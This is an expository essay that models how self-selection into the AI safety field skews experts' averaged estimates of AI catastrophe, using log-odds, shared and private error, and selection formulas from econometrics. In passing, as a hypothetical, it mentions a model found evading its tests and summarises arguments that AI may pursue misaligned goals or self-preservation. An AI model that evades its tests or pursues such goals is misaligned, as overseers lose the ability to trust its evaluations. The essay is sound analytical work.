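# Shared signal and private noise in experts' estimates of AI catastrophe

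## What goes into an expert's catastrophe estimate

An estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability someone gives that advanced artificial intelligence will cause an outcome such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. There are no past cases from which to calculate this probability, so surveyors and journalists ask people who study the subject and usually report the average or median of their replies.

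Someone who thinks the danger of AI catastrophe is negligible has little reason to spend a career on preventing it, so one would expect the field to attract worried people and its average estimate to overstate the risk. Nearly everyone in the field has read the same arguments, and this affects how large the overstatement is. People sort themselves into a field by how they differ, and shared reading doesn't separate those who join from those who don't, as long as everyone who might have joined has done the same reading. Working out how much this matters requires some notation.

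The direction of the skew depends on the field, and reversing it changes only the sign in the algebra. Worry may draw people into AI safety, while building AI systems may attract people who are less worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a report on surveys of the audience at a Harvard talk, includes both possibilities among its caveats: career selection may have lowered the estimates of the AI researchers who answered a large 2023 survey, and the Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event with a provocative title about existential risk.

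### Log-odds, mean, variance, correlation

Probabilities are awkward near 0 and 1. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds of a catastrophe, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. The usual remedy is to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. This scale has no upper or lower limit, and on it 1% is about −4.60, 5% is about −2.94, 50% is 0 and 95% is about +2.94.

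Log-odds also turn the weighing of evidence into addition. Suppose an observation is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies any prior odds by three, which adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the log-odds. A person at 5% moves to 13.6%, and a person at 50% moves to 75%. These changes differ in percentage points but are equal in log-odds, which is why it makes sense to write an estimate as a sum of contributions.

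If three people answer 1.9%, 5% and 12.5%, their log-odds are −3.94, −2.94 and −1.94. The mean is −2.94, which converts back to 5%. (Averaging the percentages directly gives 6.5%, because the highest answer has more influence on that scale.) The variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The distances here are −1, 0 and +1, and their squares sum to 2. To estimate the variance of a wider population from a sample of three, statisticians divide that sum by two instead of three, which gives 1.

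Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together. It is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they are independent. Two experts' errors are highly correlated if, on questions where one expert's estimate is too high, the other's usually is too.

### Errors about an event that happens once or never

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days can check the forecasts by counting the wet days. Experts' estimates of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way, because there is no such series of cases, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to score the estimates. If an expert says 5% and no catastrophe comes, the outcome is compatible with 5%, but also with 0.1% or 40%. Scoring each estimate by its distance from the outcome in log-odds doesn't help, because 0% and 100% lie at minus and plus infinity, so every estimate between them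 is infinitely wrong whatever happens.

We therefore measure error against θ, the log-odds that an assessor who weighed all existing evidence correctly would give, rather than against the outcome. If the evidence supports 1%, then 1% is the correct estimate and 5% is a mistake, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) describe a family of "measurement error" models, well known to statisticians, in which each forecaster's log-odds equal an ideal forecaster's log-odds plus a random personal error. These errors have mean zero and are independent across forecasters. Satopää and colleagues object that "relying on a true forecast θ invites philosophical debate", and that even if a true forecast exists, it is hard to believe that forecasters see it with independent noise.

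The objection about independence is easily met by adding a second error term to the model that all the experts share. The philosophical objection is harder to meet. Two careful assessors might start from different prior probabilities, weigh the same evidence without a mistake, and still disagree, in which case there is no single θ to use as the benchmark. But choosing a different benchmark only changes how the estimates are divided between θ and the common error. If θ is set half a unit higher, the common error falls by half a unit, and each expert's deviation from the group stays the same. The philosophical objection therefore affects conclusions about the common error, which depend on the benchmark, but not conclusions about the deviations.

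Some critics go further. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these numbers at all. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, summarises their position as a rejection of forecasts about long-run, unique or rare events in systems that are not "purely physical". It answers that probabilities at least make people accountable, since one can track who predicts AI progress well. This is only a partial answer, because a good record on AI progress is some evidence of skill but does not include the catastrophe question itself. In terms of θ, the critics' worry is that the existing evidence may constrain the benchmark so weakly that a wide range of values would pass as correct, and they may well be right. Even if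 the estimates are bad, they can still be split into parts, and doing so is most useful in that case because it separates the ways in which they can be bad.

### The model

Write x_i for the log-odds that expert i gives. Then

x_i = θ + c + e_i

where c is the shared error, the distance from the benchmark that everyone in the group has in common, and e_i is the private part, one person's deviation from what the group has in common. The sum θ + c is the shared part. Across all the people who might have joined the field, the private parts average zero. Their variance is σ². The shared error has variance τ².

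The shared error c is a single number on any one question, so its variance τ² needs an interpretation. It can be the variance of c over a long series of comparable questions, each put to a comparable group with its own shared error. Or it can represent an outsider's uncertainty about c before learning anything about this particular group. If τ is 2, a shared error of two units in either direction would not be surprising.

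The error correlation, ρ, follows from the two variances. In the simplest version of the model, private parts are unrelated to each other and to c. The only thing two experts' errors then have in common is c itself, so their covariance is τ², while each error has total variance τ² + σ². Dividing one by the other gives

ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

which is the proportion of an estimate's error variance that is shared. With σ² = 1, a τ of 0.2 gives a ρ of about 0.04 and a τ of 2 gives a ρ of 0.8. In the first case the experts are close to being separate witnesses. In the second they are closer to one witness speaking several times.

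### Four ingredients

The shared and private parts of an estimate can each contain both information and error. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) imagine a researcher who flips a fair coin twice while forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing says 25%. One who has seen the first toss says 0% or 50%, depending on how it fell. A third, who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first, also says 0% or 50%, equally often, so the answers have the same variance. That variation is all information in the second forecaster's case and all noise in the third's, but someone who saw only the answers could not tell which was which. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% before seeing any toss. If every forecaster holds that belief, the error is shared.

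The information that experts on AI risk share is mostly published arguments. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from the research group AI Impacts, begins with one that most people in the field would recognise. According to this argument, humans will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, but will not work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals, so the future will go in directions at odds with human values. To the extent that this argument is sound, everyone who has read it has adjusted their estimate in the same direction and by roughly the right amount.

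Shared error enters when the argument has a flaw that none of its readers noticed, so nobody can cite a current example. AI Impacts prints the counterargument that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals, but readers can weigh that one. An unnoticed flaw might be a mistake about how training shapes a system's goals that sounds so natural that every reader misses it. Every estimate would then be too high by a similar amount, and c would be positive. It could just as well be negative, since there may be a route to catastrophe that nobody has thought of, in which case the estimates are too low.

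Private information is what only one person knows. Suppose a researcher has spent a year watching a model find ways around its tests, in experiments the laboratory never published. The researcher should raise their estimate of catastrophe because of what they saw, but nobody else's estimate should change, since nobody else knows about it. A colleague who watched a safeguard hold up under heavy attack also has private information, and should lower their own estimate.

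Private noise is the part of an estimate that comes from an expert's temperament, mood and chance reading. *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the book they wrote with Daniel Kahneman, sorts such differences by source, using the example of judges sentencing the same cases. Some judges are harsher than others overall (level noise), the same judge is harsher on some days than on others (occasion noise), and each judge reacts differently to particular kinds of case (pattern noise). In one study the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of three and a half years. Estimates of AI catastrophe can vary in the same three ways. One expert may be gloomy about everything, another may have filled in the survey after a bad week, and a third may find stories about deceptive machines especially gripping.

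The philosopher and economist Philip Trammell has described the last kind in nearly the same terms. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes his essay, in which an argument's apparent force is its "true strength" plus a random error with mean zero, or θ plus e_i for a single argument. Trammell's version has no c, since his errors cancel over a large enough crowd of readers, and it does not allow for an argument that misleads everyone in the same direction.

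Private information also complicates the simple model. The benchmark θ rests on all existing evidence, including the laboratory researcher's year of unpublished work. The rest of the field lacks that evidence, which contributes to the shared error c, and the researcher's e_i offsets some of that contribution. For this researcher, e_i therefore tends to run against c, whereas they are unrelated in the formula for ρ. This matters little where e_i is mostly temperament, but a good deal where it is mostly knowledge, because a large deviation from the group may then bring the estimate closer to the benchmark.

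### One spread, three shared errors

The three people from earlier answered 1.9%, 5% and 12.5%. Suppose their private components are −1, 0 and +1. The answers still don't determine θ and c separately, so very different pairs of values fit equally well.

| | Small shared error | Large error upwards | Large error downwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark θ | −3.14 (4.1%) | −4.94 (0.7%) | −0.94 (28%) |
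| Shared error c | +0.2 | +2 | −2 |
| Private parts | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Answers | 1.9%, 5%, 12.5% | 1.9%, 5%, 12.5% | 1.9%, 5%, 12.5% |

A surveyor would see the same three estimates in every column, but their accuracy differs. In the first column, the middle estimate is about right. In the second, it is seven times too high, and even the lowest estimate overstates the risk. In the third, even the highest estimate understates it.

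Subtracting one expert's estimate from another's cancels both θ and c: x_i − x_j = e_i − e_j. Measures of spread depend only on such differences, so they reflect only the private noise. With ten thousand more respondents, we could estimate σ² and the sum θ + c very precisely, but c would be as unknown as before. Closer agreement wouldn't help either. If the three experts had said 4.8%, 5% and 5.2%, their private noise would be tiny, but c could still be 2. Connecting the spread with the shared error requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that people who disagree widely have probably also read different things.

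In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe teams of five friends shooting at targets, with each team sharing one rifle. One team's shots cluster on the bull's-eye. Another's cluster just as tightly somewhere else, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, anyone can see how much each team's shots scatter, but not which of these two teams did better. Kahneman and his co-authors consider this good news, because it means noise can be measured without knowing the truth. For catastrophe estimates it is mostly bad news, because we can see only how much the estimates scatter, and the field's common reading list may skew them all in the same direction, as a bent gunsight would.

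Satopää and colleagues (2021) call separating noise from bias in forecasts of a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". They instead have the same forecasters predict many events whose outcomes become known, and estimate the expected bias and noise across all of them. Applying a value of τ² from such questions to AI catastrophe assumes that experts share about as much error on AI catastrophe as they do on those questions. A single survey on one question can be used to estimate σ² but not ρ.

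### An early version of the idea

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives an early version of the argument about who enters a field, but applies it to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, not to estimates of catastrophe. It treats a person's forecast as the result of their knowledge of AI and somewhat independent factors, such as general optimism and an understanding of the history of technology. Optimists, meaning people who expect human-level AI soon, are more likely to go into AI, and even more likely to go into artificial general intelligence (AGI), which at the time was a small subfield that aimed directly at human-level systems. Experts would then lean towards early dates for reasons unrelated to their expertise.

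AI Impacts compares experts with "random people who became well informed". This is the right comparison because it isolates the effect of selection. Giving random people the experts' knowledge holds the shared part fixed while temperament varies as it does in the population. Comparing experts with the general public would mix the effects of knowledge and temperament. (The match with the notation is imperfect, since some of an expert's knowledge is private.) AI Impacts adds that the bias arises only to the extent that predictions rest on personal judgment rather than an explicit procedure. If everyone followed the same procedure, σ² would be zero and selection could not bias the estimates. *Group Differences in AI Predictions* describes the mechanism in which forecasters who are unbiased but noisy still make up a biased field if only the most optimistic of them enter it.

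The evidence came from a collection of public predictions assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. For predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. Grace (2015) reports in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that about 85% of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did. The figures are dated, and they were rough even then. They rest on 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers, made over at least twelve years, and a colleague of Grace's had sorted the people into groups quickly, using his own knowledge of the field and some searching.

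The gap could also have causes other than selection. AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out, since AGI researchers may have been close enough to the work to see something others had not yet heard about. Grace adds the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. She tried to tell the explanations apart by comparing the shapes of the two groups' curves. Selection should make the AGI curve look like the early end of the AI curve, while the planning fallacy should shorten all the waiting times by some fraction. However, all the explanations turned out to predict similar curves, and all of them roughly fitted the data.

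The notation makes it plain why she got stuck. Put the dates on a suitable scale and take the difference between the two groups' averages. The benchmark cancels, which leaves

gap = (c_AGI − c_AI) + (ē_AGI − ē_AI)

where ē is the average private part in a group, measured from the same zero for both. Knowledge or illusions that a whole subfield has in common change the first bracket. Selection on temperament changes the second. There is one observed number and there are two unknowns. AI Impacts suggest that the gap is at least a ceiling, so that the selection bias is probably no larger than the two decades. That holds only if the first bracket does not run the other way. Had AGI researchers' experience taught them that the problem was harder than it looked, selection could have been worth three decades and expertise could have cancelled one of them. AI Impacts see few salient reasons to expect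 an offset of that kind, though they grant that expertise could go either way.

Selection into a field biases a published average only because surveys ask some groups more than others. AI Impacts points out that if everyone's prediction counted equally, people's choice of group would not matter. But 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a separate bias, in which people who predict early dates are more likely to volunteer them, partly because an imminent event is more worrying and makes a better book. It puts the effect at less than a decade.

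An obvious remedy is to ask a wider range of people. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a later review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends looking beyond the people who work on AGI directly to AI researchers in general. It also warns against discounting company leaders entirely, because they have the best view of the next generation of systems. Both recommendations are sound, but they conflict. A wider sample brings the average private part closer to zero, but it also changes the shared part by including people who know less about the newest systems.

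## Why entry into the field skews only the private part

A comment in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI with surveys of philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but that is poor evidence that most philosophers are. Plenty of philosophers know the arguments for God's existence, find them weak, and choose another subject. They differ from the specialists more in how convincing they found the arguments than in what they have read, and e_i represents that difference.

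### The entry rule

Suppose that a person joins the field if their log-odds of catastrophe exceed some threshold t, and otherwise does something else. The threshold stands for whatever makes the career worth choosing, such as pay, prestige and the alternatives, and for now it is the same for everyone. Person i enters if

x_i > t

Replacing x_i with θ + c + e_i and moving the shared part to the other side gives

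e_i > t − θ − c

The right-hand side is the same for everyone, so whether a person enters the field depends only on whether the private part of their estimate is high enough.

Every entrant's estimate contains the whole of θ + c, so the shared part passes into their average unchanged:

entrants' mean = θ + c + (mean of e_i among people with e_i > t − θ − c)

To put a number on the last term, we need to know how the private parts are distributed. Assume that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) Dividing e_i by σ gives z_i, the number of standard deviations by which person i differs from the average. In these units a person enters if z_i exceeds

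α = (t − θ − c)/σ

In these units, the height of the bell curve at z is φ(z), which measures how common people near z are. The proportion of people below z is Φ(z), so the proportion who enter is 1 − Φ(α).

The mean of z_i among the entrants is the area under zφ(z) from α upwards, divided by the proportion who enter. The slope of the bell curve at z happens to be −zφ(z), so that area is simply φ(α). The mean is therefore

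λ(α) = φ(α)/(1 − Φ(α))

In words, λ(α) is how many standard deviations the average entrant lies above the average person who could have entered. Multiplying by σ converts it back to log-odds:

entrants' mean = θ + c + σλ(α)

The selection bias is σλ(α). Greene's econometrics textbook chapter, *Limited Dependent Variables*, gives the same result for any normal variable observed only above a cut-off. Greene calls λ the inverse Mills ratio. Economists often trace this treatment of selection to Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979), which applied it to women's labour supply. Researchers can observe working hours only for women who have jobs.

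The mean of the cases above a cut-off can be a very poor guide to the whole population. Greene cites a 1987 newspaper article that reported that the "typical" upper-affluent American made $142,000 a year. The survey covered only households with incomes of at least $100,000, about 2% of the total. The average for all American households was about $25,000.

### A population centred on 5%

Suppose the estimates of people who might join the field are centred on 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds, and the most worried tenth join. For the top tenth, α is about 1.28 and λ is about 1.755. The result then depends on σ.

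| σ | Estimate needed to enter | Selection bias (log-odds) | Entrants' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 26% | 2.63 | 42% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 1.76 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.88 | 11% |
| 0 | – | 0 | 5% |

With σ = 1.5, about two-thirds of the population give estimates between 1.2% and 19%, and the entrants average 42%. With σ = 0.5, the same two-thirds give estimates between 3% and 8%, and the entrants average 11%. Nine people in ten stay out in both cases, but selection raises the average less in the second case because the population's estimates vary less. Reporting the median instead of the mean makes little difference. The median entrant is at the 95th percentile of the population, which with σ = 1.5 means an estimate of 38%.

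At σ = 0 everyone says 5%, so there is no most worried tenth. If a tenth of them enter the field, something other than their estimates must have decided who entered, perhaps who happened to get a grant, and the entrants' estimates still average 5%. They may all be badly wrong, because c can be any size, but everyone who stayed out is wrong by the same amount.

This holds for any distribution, normal or not. Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, explain an identity that Meng had published earlier, in which the gap between a sample's mean and its population's mean is a product of three factors:

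gap = correlation × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and the correlation is between a person's value and whether they are in the sample. If everyone has the same value, σ is zero and so is the gap. When a tenth of people enter, the square root is 3. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the gap is at most 3σ whatever the shape of the distribution. In the normal case the correlation is about 0.585, which gives the earlier figure of 1.755σ.

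A larger survey of the same field doesn't remove the bias. Craiu and colleagues give the example of polls before the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between voting for Trump and having one's answer recorded, whatever that answer was, was only about −0.005, yet it made the answers of 2.3 million potential voters no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400 people who all respond truthfully. The correlation would be far stronger in a field that people join because of their estimates.

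The table holds the fraction who enter at a tenth, so the threshold has to fall as σ shrinks and people become more alike. If the threshold stays at 10% while the population is centred on 5%, fewer people enter as σ shrinks. With σ = 0.25, only about 14 people in ten thousand enter, and they average 10.7%. As σ falls further, their average approaches 10%, not 5%, and at σ = 0 nobody enters. So the bias disappears smoothly if the share who enter is fixed, or if the threshold is below the population's average.

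Entry can skew the average even if the private part of each estimate contains no mistakes, only private information. Suppose researchers who have watched a model evade its tests become worried and enter the field, while those who have watched a safeguard hold up work on something else. Each entrant may have drawn the right conclusion from what they saw, but their average estimate is still too high for the population as a whole, because it leaves out the reassuring observations of those who stayed out.

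### What a change in the shared part does

The shared part affects how many people enter the field and, through α, the size of the bias, but not which of two people is more likely to enter.

With the threshold at 10%, σ = 1.5 and a population centred on 5%, about 31% of people enter, and their estimates average 22.5%. If a persuasive but flawed article then raises everyone's estimate by one unit of log-odds, the centre of the population moves from 5% to 12.5% and 57% of people enter, but the entrants' average rises only to 29%.

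Without newcomers, the field's average would have risen from 22.5% to 44%. But the article also brings in another 26% of the population, who were previously not quite worried enough to join. These newcomers average 15%, which pulls the field's average most of the way back down.

The same effect gives the rate at which the entrants' mean follows the shared part. Let the shared part rise by a small amount d. Each existing entrant's estimate rises by d. The newcomers number dλ/σ for each existing entrant, and they arrive at the threshold, which lies σ(λ − α) below the entrants' mean. They lower the mean by the product of these two quantities, dλ(λ − α). Per unit of shared change, the entrants' mean therefore moves by

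1 − λ(λ − α)

Calculus gives the same answer. The derivative of λ with respect to α is λ(λ − α). Raising the shared part by one unit lowers α by 1/σ, so σλ(α) changes by −λ(λ − α). Greene also derives the factor λ(λ − α) and shows that it always lies between zero and one.

The fraction of a change in the shared part that reaches the field's average depends on how selective the field is. It is about 0.71 when nine people in ten enter, 0.36 when half do, and 0.17 when a tenth do. In the example with the article, it rises from 0.27 to 0.40 as the field grows, so a full unit of change in the shared part adds only a third of a unit to the average.

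A large shared error can therefore have little effect on the average estimate in a very selective field. Suppose that estimates in a population are centred on 5%, again with σ = 1.5, and that 1% of the population enters the field. The entrants' estimates average 74%. If a shared error then raises every estimate by two units while the entry threshold stays the same, the field becomes sixteen times as large, but its average rises only to 79%. The change is much easier to detect by counting entrants than by following their average estimate.

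Shared error affects a field's size more than its average estimate, but size alone can't establish shared error because the threshold for joining can move too. Higher salaries or a new source of funding, for example, would persuade less worried people to join. The table compares a one-unit rise in everyone's estimates with a one-unit fall in the threshold, starting from the same field.

| | Original field | Shared part up by 1 | Threshold down by 1 |
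|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the population | 5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Estimate needed to enter | 10% | 10% | 3.9% |
| Share who enter | 31% | 57% | 57% |
| Selection bias (log-odds) | 1.71 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Entrants' mean | 22.5% | 29% | 13% |

The two changes have the same effect on the number of entrants, but they move the average in opposite directions. A field's average should fall if the field grows because money makes it easier to join, and rise a little if it grows because everyone has become more worried. Telling these causes apart would require the number of eligible people and σ to stay roughly constant, which rarely happens in real fields.

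Selection also narrows the spread of opinion. Greene shows that the variance among entrants is σ² multiplied by the same factor, 1 − λ(λ − α). With σ = 1.5 and a tenth of people entering, the standard deviation within the field is only about 0.62. A survey of entrants alone would underestimate σ, and the field would look more united than the population it came from even if its members had never discussed the question.

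### What the result assumes

The derivation treats c as equal for everyone who might have entered the field, which is doubtful if people outside it have read less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. It also found that the least concerned participants were the least familiar with such concepts. When exposure to the arguments affects who enters, selection can skew the shared part as well.

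The rule also makes entry depend only on the estimate. Real people choose careers for other reasons too, such as a friend's recommendation, a liking for mathematics, or an office near home. Greene treats this as "incidental truncation", where the cut-off applies to one quantity but we want to measure another. His example is a survey of incomes that includes only people with a net worth of at least $500,000. The survey may include some people with low incomes, but its average would still be too high, because wealth and income tend to go together.

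Here the cut-off applies to a person's overall motivation to join, and we want to know about their estimate. If r is the correlation between the two across the eligible population, and both are normal, the bias becomes

selection bias = rσλ(α)

where α is now the threshold for motivation, measured in standard deviations from the average. In the example with σ = 1.5 and a tenth entering, r = 1 gives the original 42%, but r = 0.5 brings the entrants' mean down to 16%. If people join for reasons entirely unrelated to their estimates, r is zero and they average 5%, however few of them get in.

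This version also allows for the years between joining the field and answering a survey. An expert who joined after an alarming month and has since calmed down no longer has the private part of the estimate that led them to join. The skew therefore depends on the correlation between a person's motivation when they joined and their estimate now, which is high if entry selects on lasting temperament and low if it selects on passing moods. The example's 42% is close to a worst case for a normal population with that spread, because it assumes that worry alone decides who enters and that nobody's worry changes afterwards.

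The last assumption is that the private parts are roughly normal, though some departures from normality do little harm. *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Heckman and Honore, 1990) tests which conclusions of a standard economic model of how people sort themselves into occupations hold without normality. Most of the main results hold for log-concave distributions, in which the logarithm of the curve's height bends downwards everywhere, as it does for the bell curve. Log-convex distributions, in which it bends upwards, provide counterexamples.

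For catastrophe estimates, log-concavity is enough to ensure that a shared increase in worry never lowers the entrants' average. Without it, the average can fall sharply. Suppose ninety people are at 5% and ten are at 50%, with the threshold at 10%. Only the ten enter, so the field's average is 50%. If everyone's log-odds rise by one unit, the ninety move to 12.5% and enter, while the ten move to 73%. The field's average, taken in log-odds, is now 16%, so it has fallen by two-thirds even though everyone has become more worried. If opinion on AI risk splits into two camps, the smooth results above could be a poor guide to what happens when one of the camps reaches the threshold.

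### When worried people leave

Selection can also make an average too low. Professional forecasters with no particular commitment to AI safety may leave to work on it if they become very worried about AI, and a survey of the forecasters who remain would miss them. It would then be a mistake to treat the remaining forecasters as a neutral standard and attribute the whole difference between their average and the safety field's to bias in the safety field.

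This objection is correct, and the model already contains it. The people who stay are those with z_i below α. The area under zφ(z) up to α is −φ(α), and the proportion who stay is Φ(α), so

stayers' mean = θ + c − σφ(α)/Φ(α)

Greene covers this case in the same theorem with the other form of λ, which is negative because the cut-off removes the top of the distribution instead of the bottom. The formula also applies to a field that attracts unworried people in the first place. If the least worried tenth of a population centred on 5% with σ = 1.5 went into building AI systems, they would average about 0.4%.

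The effect of a departure depends on how many people leave. The whole population still averages θ + c, so the two groups' biases, weighted by group size, must cancel. In the example, if the top tenth leave, they average 42%, while the nine-tenths who stay average 3.8% instead of 5%. If only the top 2% leave, the rest average 4.7%, a difference too small for a survey of ordinary size to detect. AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. It reasoned that most of the bias should be in the selected groups because the groups left behind were much larger.

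The objection is strong when a large part of the group leaves. If forecasters are centred on 1%, with σ = 1.5, and everyone above 1% moves into safety work, the half who stay average 0.3% and the half who leave average 3.2%. These averages differ tenfold even though both groups have read the same things and share the same error. Nobody has learned anything or changed their mind, so each average should be compared with the 1% that the whole group averaged before the split. But it is hard to believe that half of any forecasting group has left for this reason, and career changes depend on much besides a probability, so the actual effect is probably far smaller.

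Both kinds of selection can act on the same people. Someone who answers surveys about AI risk may be worried enough to find the subject interesting but not worried enough to change careers for it. If α is the lower cut-off and β the upper one, both in standard deviations, the bias is

σ(φ(α) − φ(β))/(Φ(β) − Φ(α))

The skew is zero if the two cut-offs remove equal shares from the bottom and the top. Otherwise, the average shifts away from the end that loses more people. Suppose that, in the population centred on 5% with σ = 1.5, the less worried half never take an interest in the field. The other half average 15%. If the most worried tenth of the original population then leave for safety work, the average of those who remain falls to 11%, which is still more than twice the population's 5%.

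## How the shared part can be skewed as well

Selection can also skew the shared part unless we hold the topic and the reading list fixed. Shared errors vary by topic, and different groups of people have read different things.

### A field for the danger that looks worst

People worry about many possible catastrophes, including AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Each danger k has its own benchmark θ_k and shared error c_k. Over a large population the private noise averages out, so the average estimate for danger k is θ_k + c_k. If σ and the threshold for joining are the same for every danger, the one with the highest θ_k + c_k attracts the most people to its field.

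Suppose there are twenty equally serious dangers, and their shared errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The largest field forms around the danger with the largest shared error, c_k. The highest of twenty normal draws is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected shared error for that danger is about 1.87τ. If every benchmark is 5% and τ is 1, the population's average estimate for that danger is about 25%. If the most worried tenth join the field, with σ = 1.5 as before, their estimates average 83%.

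Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to disappoint, even if each estimate is unbiased before the choice, because an option is more likely to rank first if its error is positive. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment.

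The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best option can then rank first on that value. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of the printed 0.22, and at two standard deviations it is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

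The same applies to dangers. Let their benchmarks vary normally with standard deviation s. The expected shared error of the danger judged worst is then

1.87τ × τ/√(τ² + s²)

If the benchmarks vary as much as the shared errors (s = τ), this is 1.32τ, and if they vary twice as much, it is 0.84τ. It would also be smaller if people chose their topic partly for other reasons, such as whether they could do anything about it. General gloom about technology that raised all twenty estimates equally wouldn't affect which danger came top, so τ should include only the errors that differ between topics. I'd therefore treat 1.87τ as an extreme case.

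Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, moving it further when the estimates are noisier. *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, published a year later, overlaps a good deal with their paper, as one of its authors recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. Both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can use the whole set of options to estimate how far to move each estimate. Applying this to dangers would require estimates for dangers that no field ever formed around, which a survey of one field can't supply.

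### The unilateralist's curse

In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, harm comes from independent private errors. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead.

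In their model, each agent's estimate of an initiative's value is the true value plus an independent error, and an agent acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is about 50% with four agents and about 97% with twenty. Entry into a field follows a similar rule, since in both cases the people who act are those with unusually high private errors.

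Averaging solves this problem. Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. As a group with independent errors grows, its average estimate tends towards the truth, while its highest estimate moves further above the truth. If the twenty nations averaged their estimates before acting, they would almost never release the aerosols. Averaging over people doesn't reduce the optimizer's curse, because every person's estimate for danger k contains the same c_k.

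Shared errors also change how the number of nations affects the risk of a mistaken release. If all the nations relied on one flawed climate model and had no private errors, they would all act or all hold back. The chance of a mistaken release would then be 16% whether there were two nations or two hundred.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which agents hold back enough to offset the curse, which they can do without talking to each other. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two agents should each act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and four agents only if their own estimate exceeds 1. It is open to dispute whether the world needs more of this restraint. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support their case.

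### Arguments that outsiders have not read

So far everyone who might join the field has read the same things. To drop this assumption, add a term for what a group has in common beyond what everyone shares:

x_ig = θ + c + u_g + e_ig

Here g is the group that person i belongs to, and u_g is the effect of the arguments that only this group has read. Suppose there are two groups, readers and non-readers of the case for AI catastrophe, and u_g is 2 for readers and 0 for non-readers. Of 1,000 people, 200 are readers. Non-readers' estimates are centred on 2% and readers' on 13%, σ is 1 in both groups, and people join if their estimate exceeds 10%.

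| | Join the field | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 124, averaging 22% | 76, averaging 5% |
| Non-readers | 36, averaging 14% | 764, averaging 1.8% |
| Everyone | 160, averaging 20% | 840, averaging 2% |

A surveyor who compares insiders with outsiders finds 20% against 2%, a gap of 2.5 units of log-odds. It is tempting to call all of this selection bias, or to call all of it expertise. If q is the proportion of readers in each camp, the gap is

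gap = (q_in − q_out)(u_readers − u_non-readers) + (ē_in − ē_out)

Readers make up about 77% of the field and 9% of the outsiders, so the first term is about 1.37 and the second about 1.13. A little over half of the gap comes from what people have read, and the rest comes from differences in the private part of their estimates.

Neither figure depends on whether the arguments are sound. If they are sound, readers on average weigh them correctly, and c is zero, then the benchmark is 13%, the insiders are half a unit too high, and the outsiders are two units too low. If instead the arguments are worthless, the benchmark is 2%, the outsiders are right on average, and the insiders are 2.5 units too high. Every number in the table is the same in both cases, so a critic who says that the field has persuaded itself to worry without good reason and an insider who says that outsiders haven't read the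 arguments can agree on all the data.

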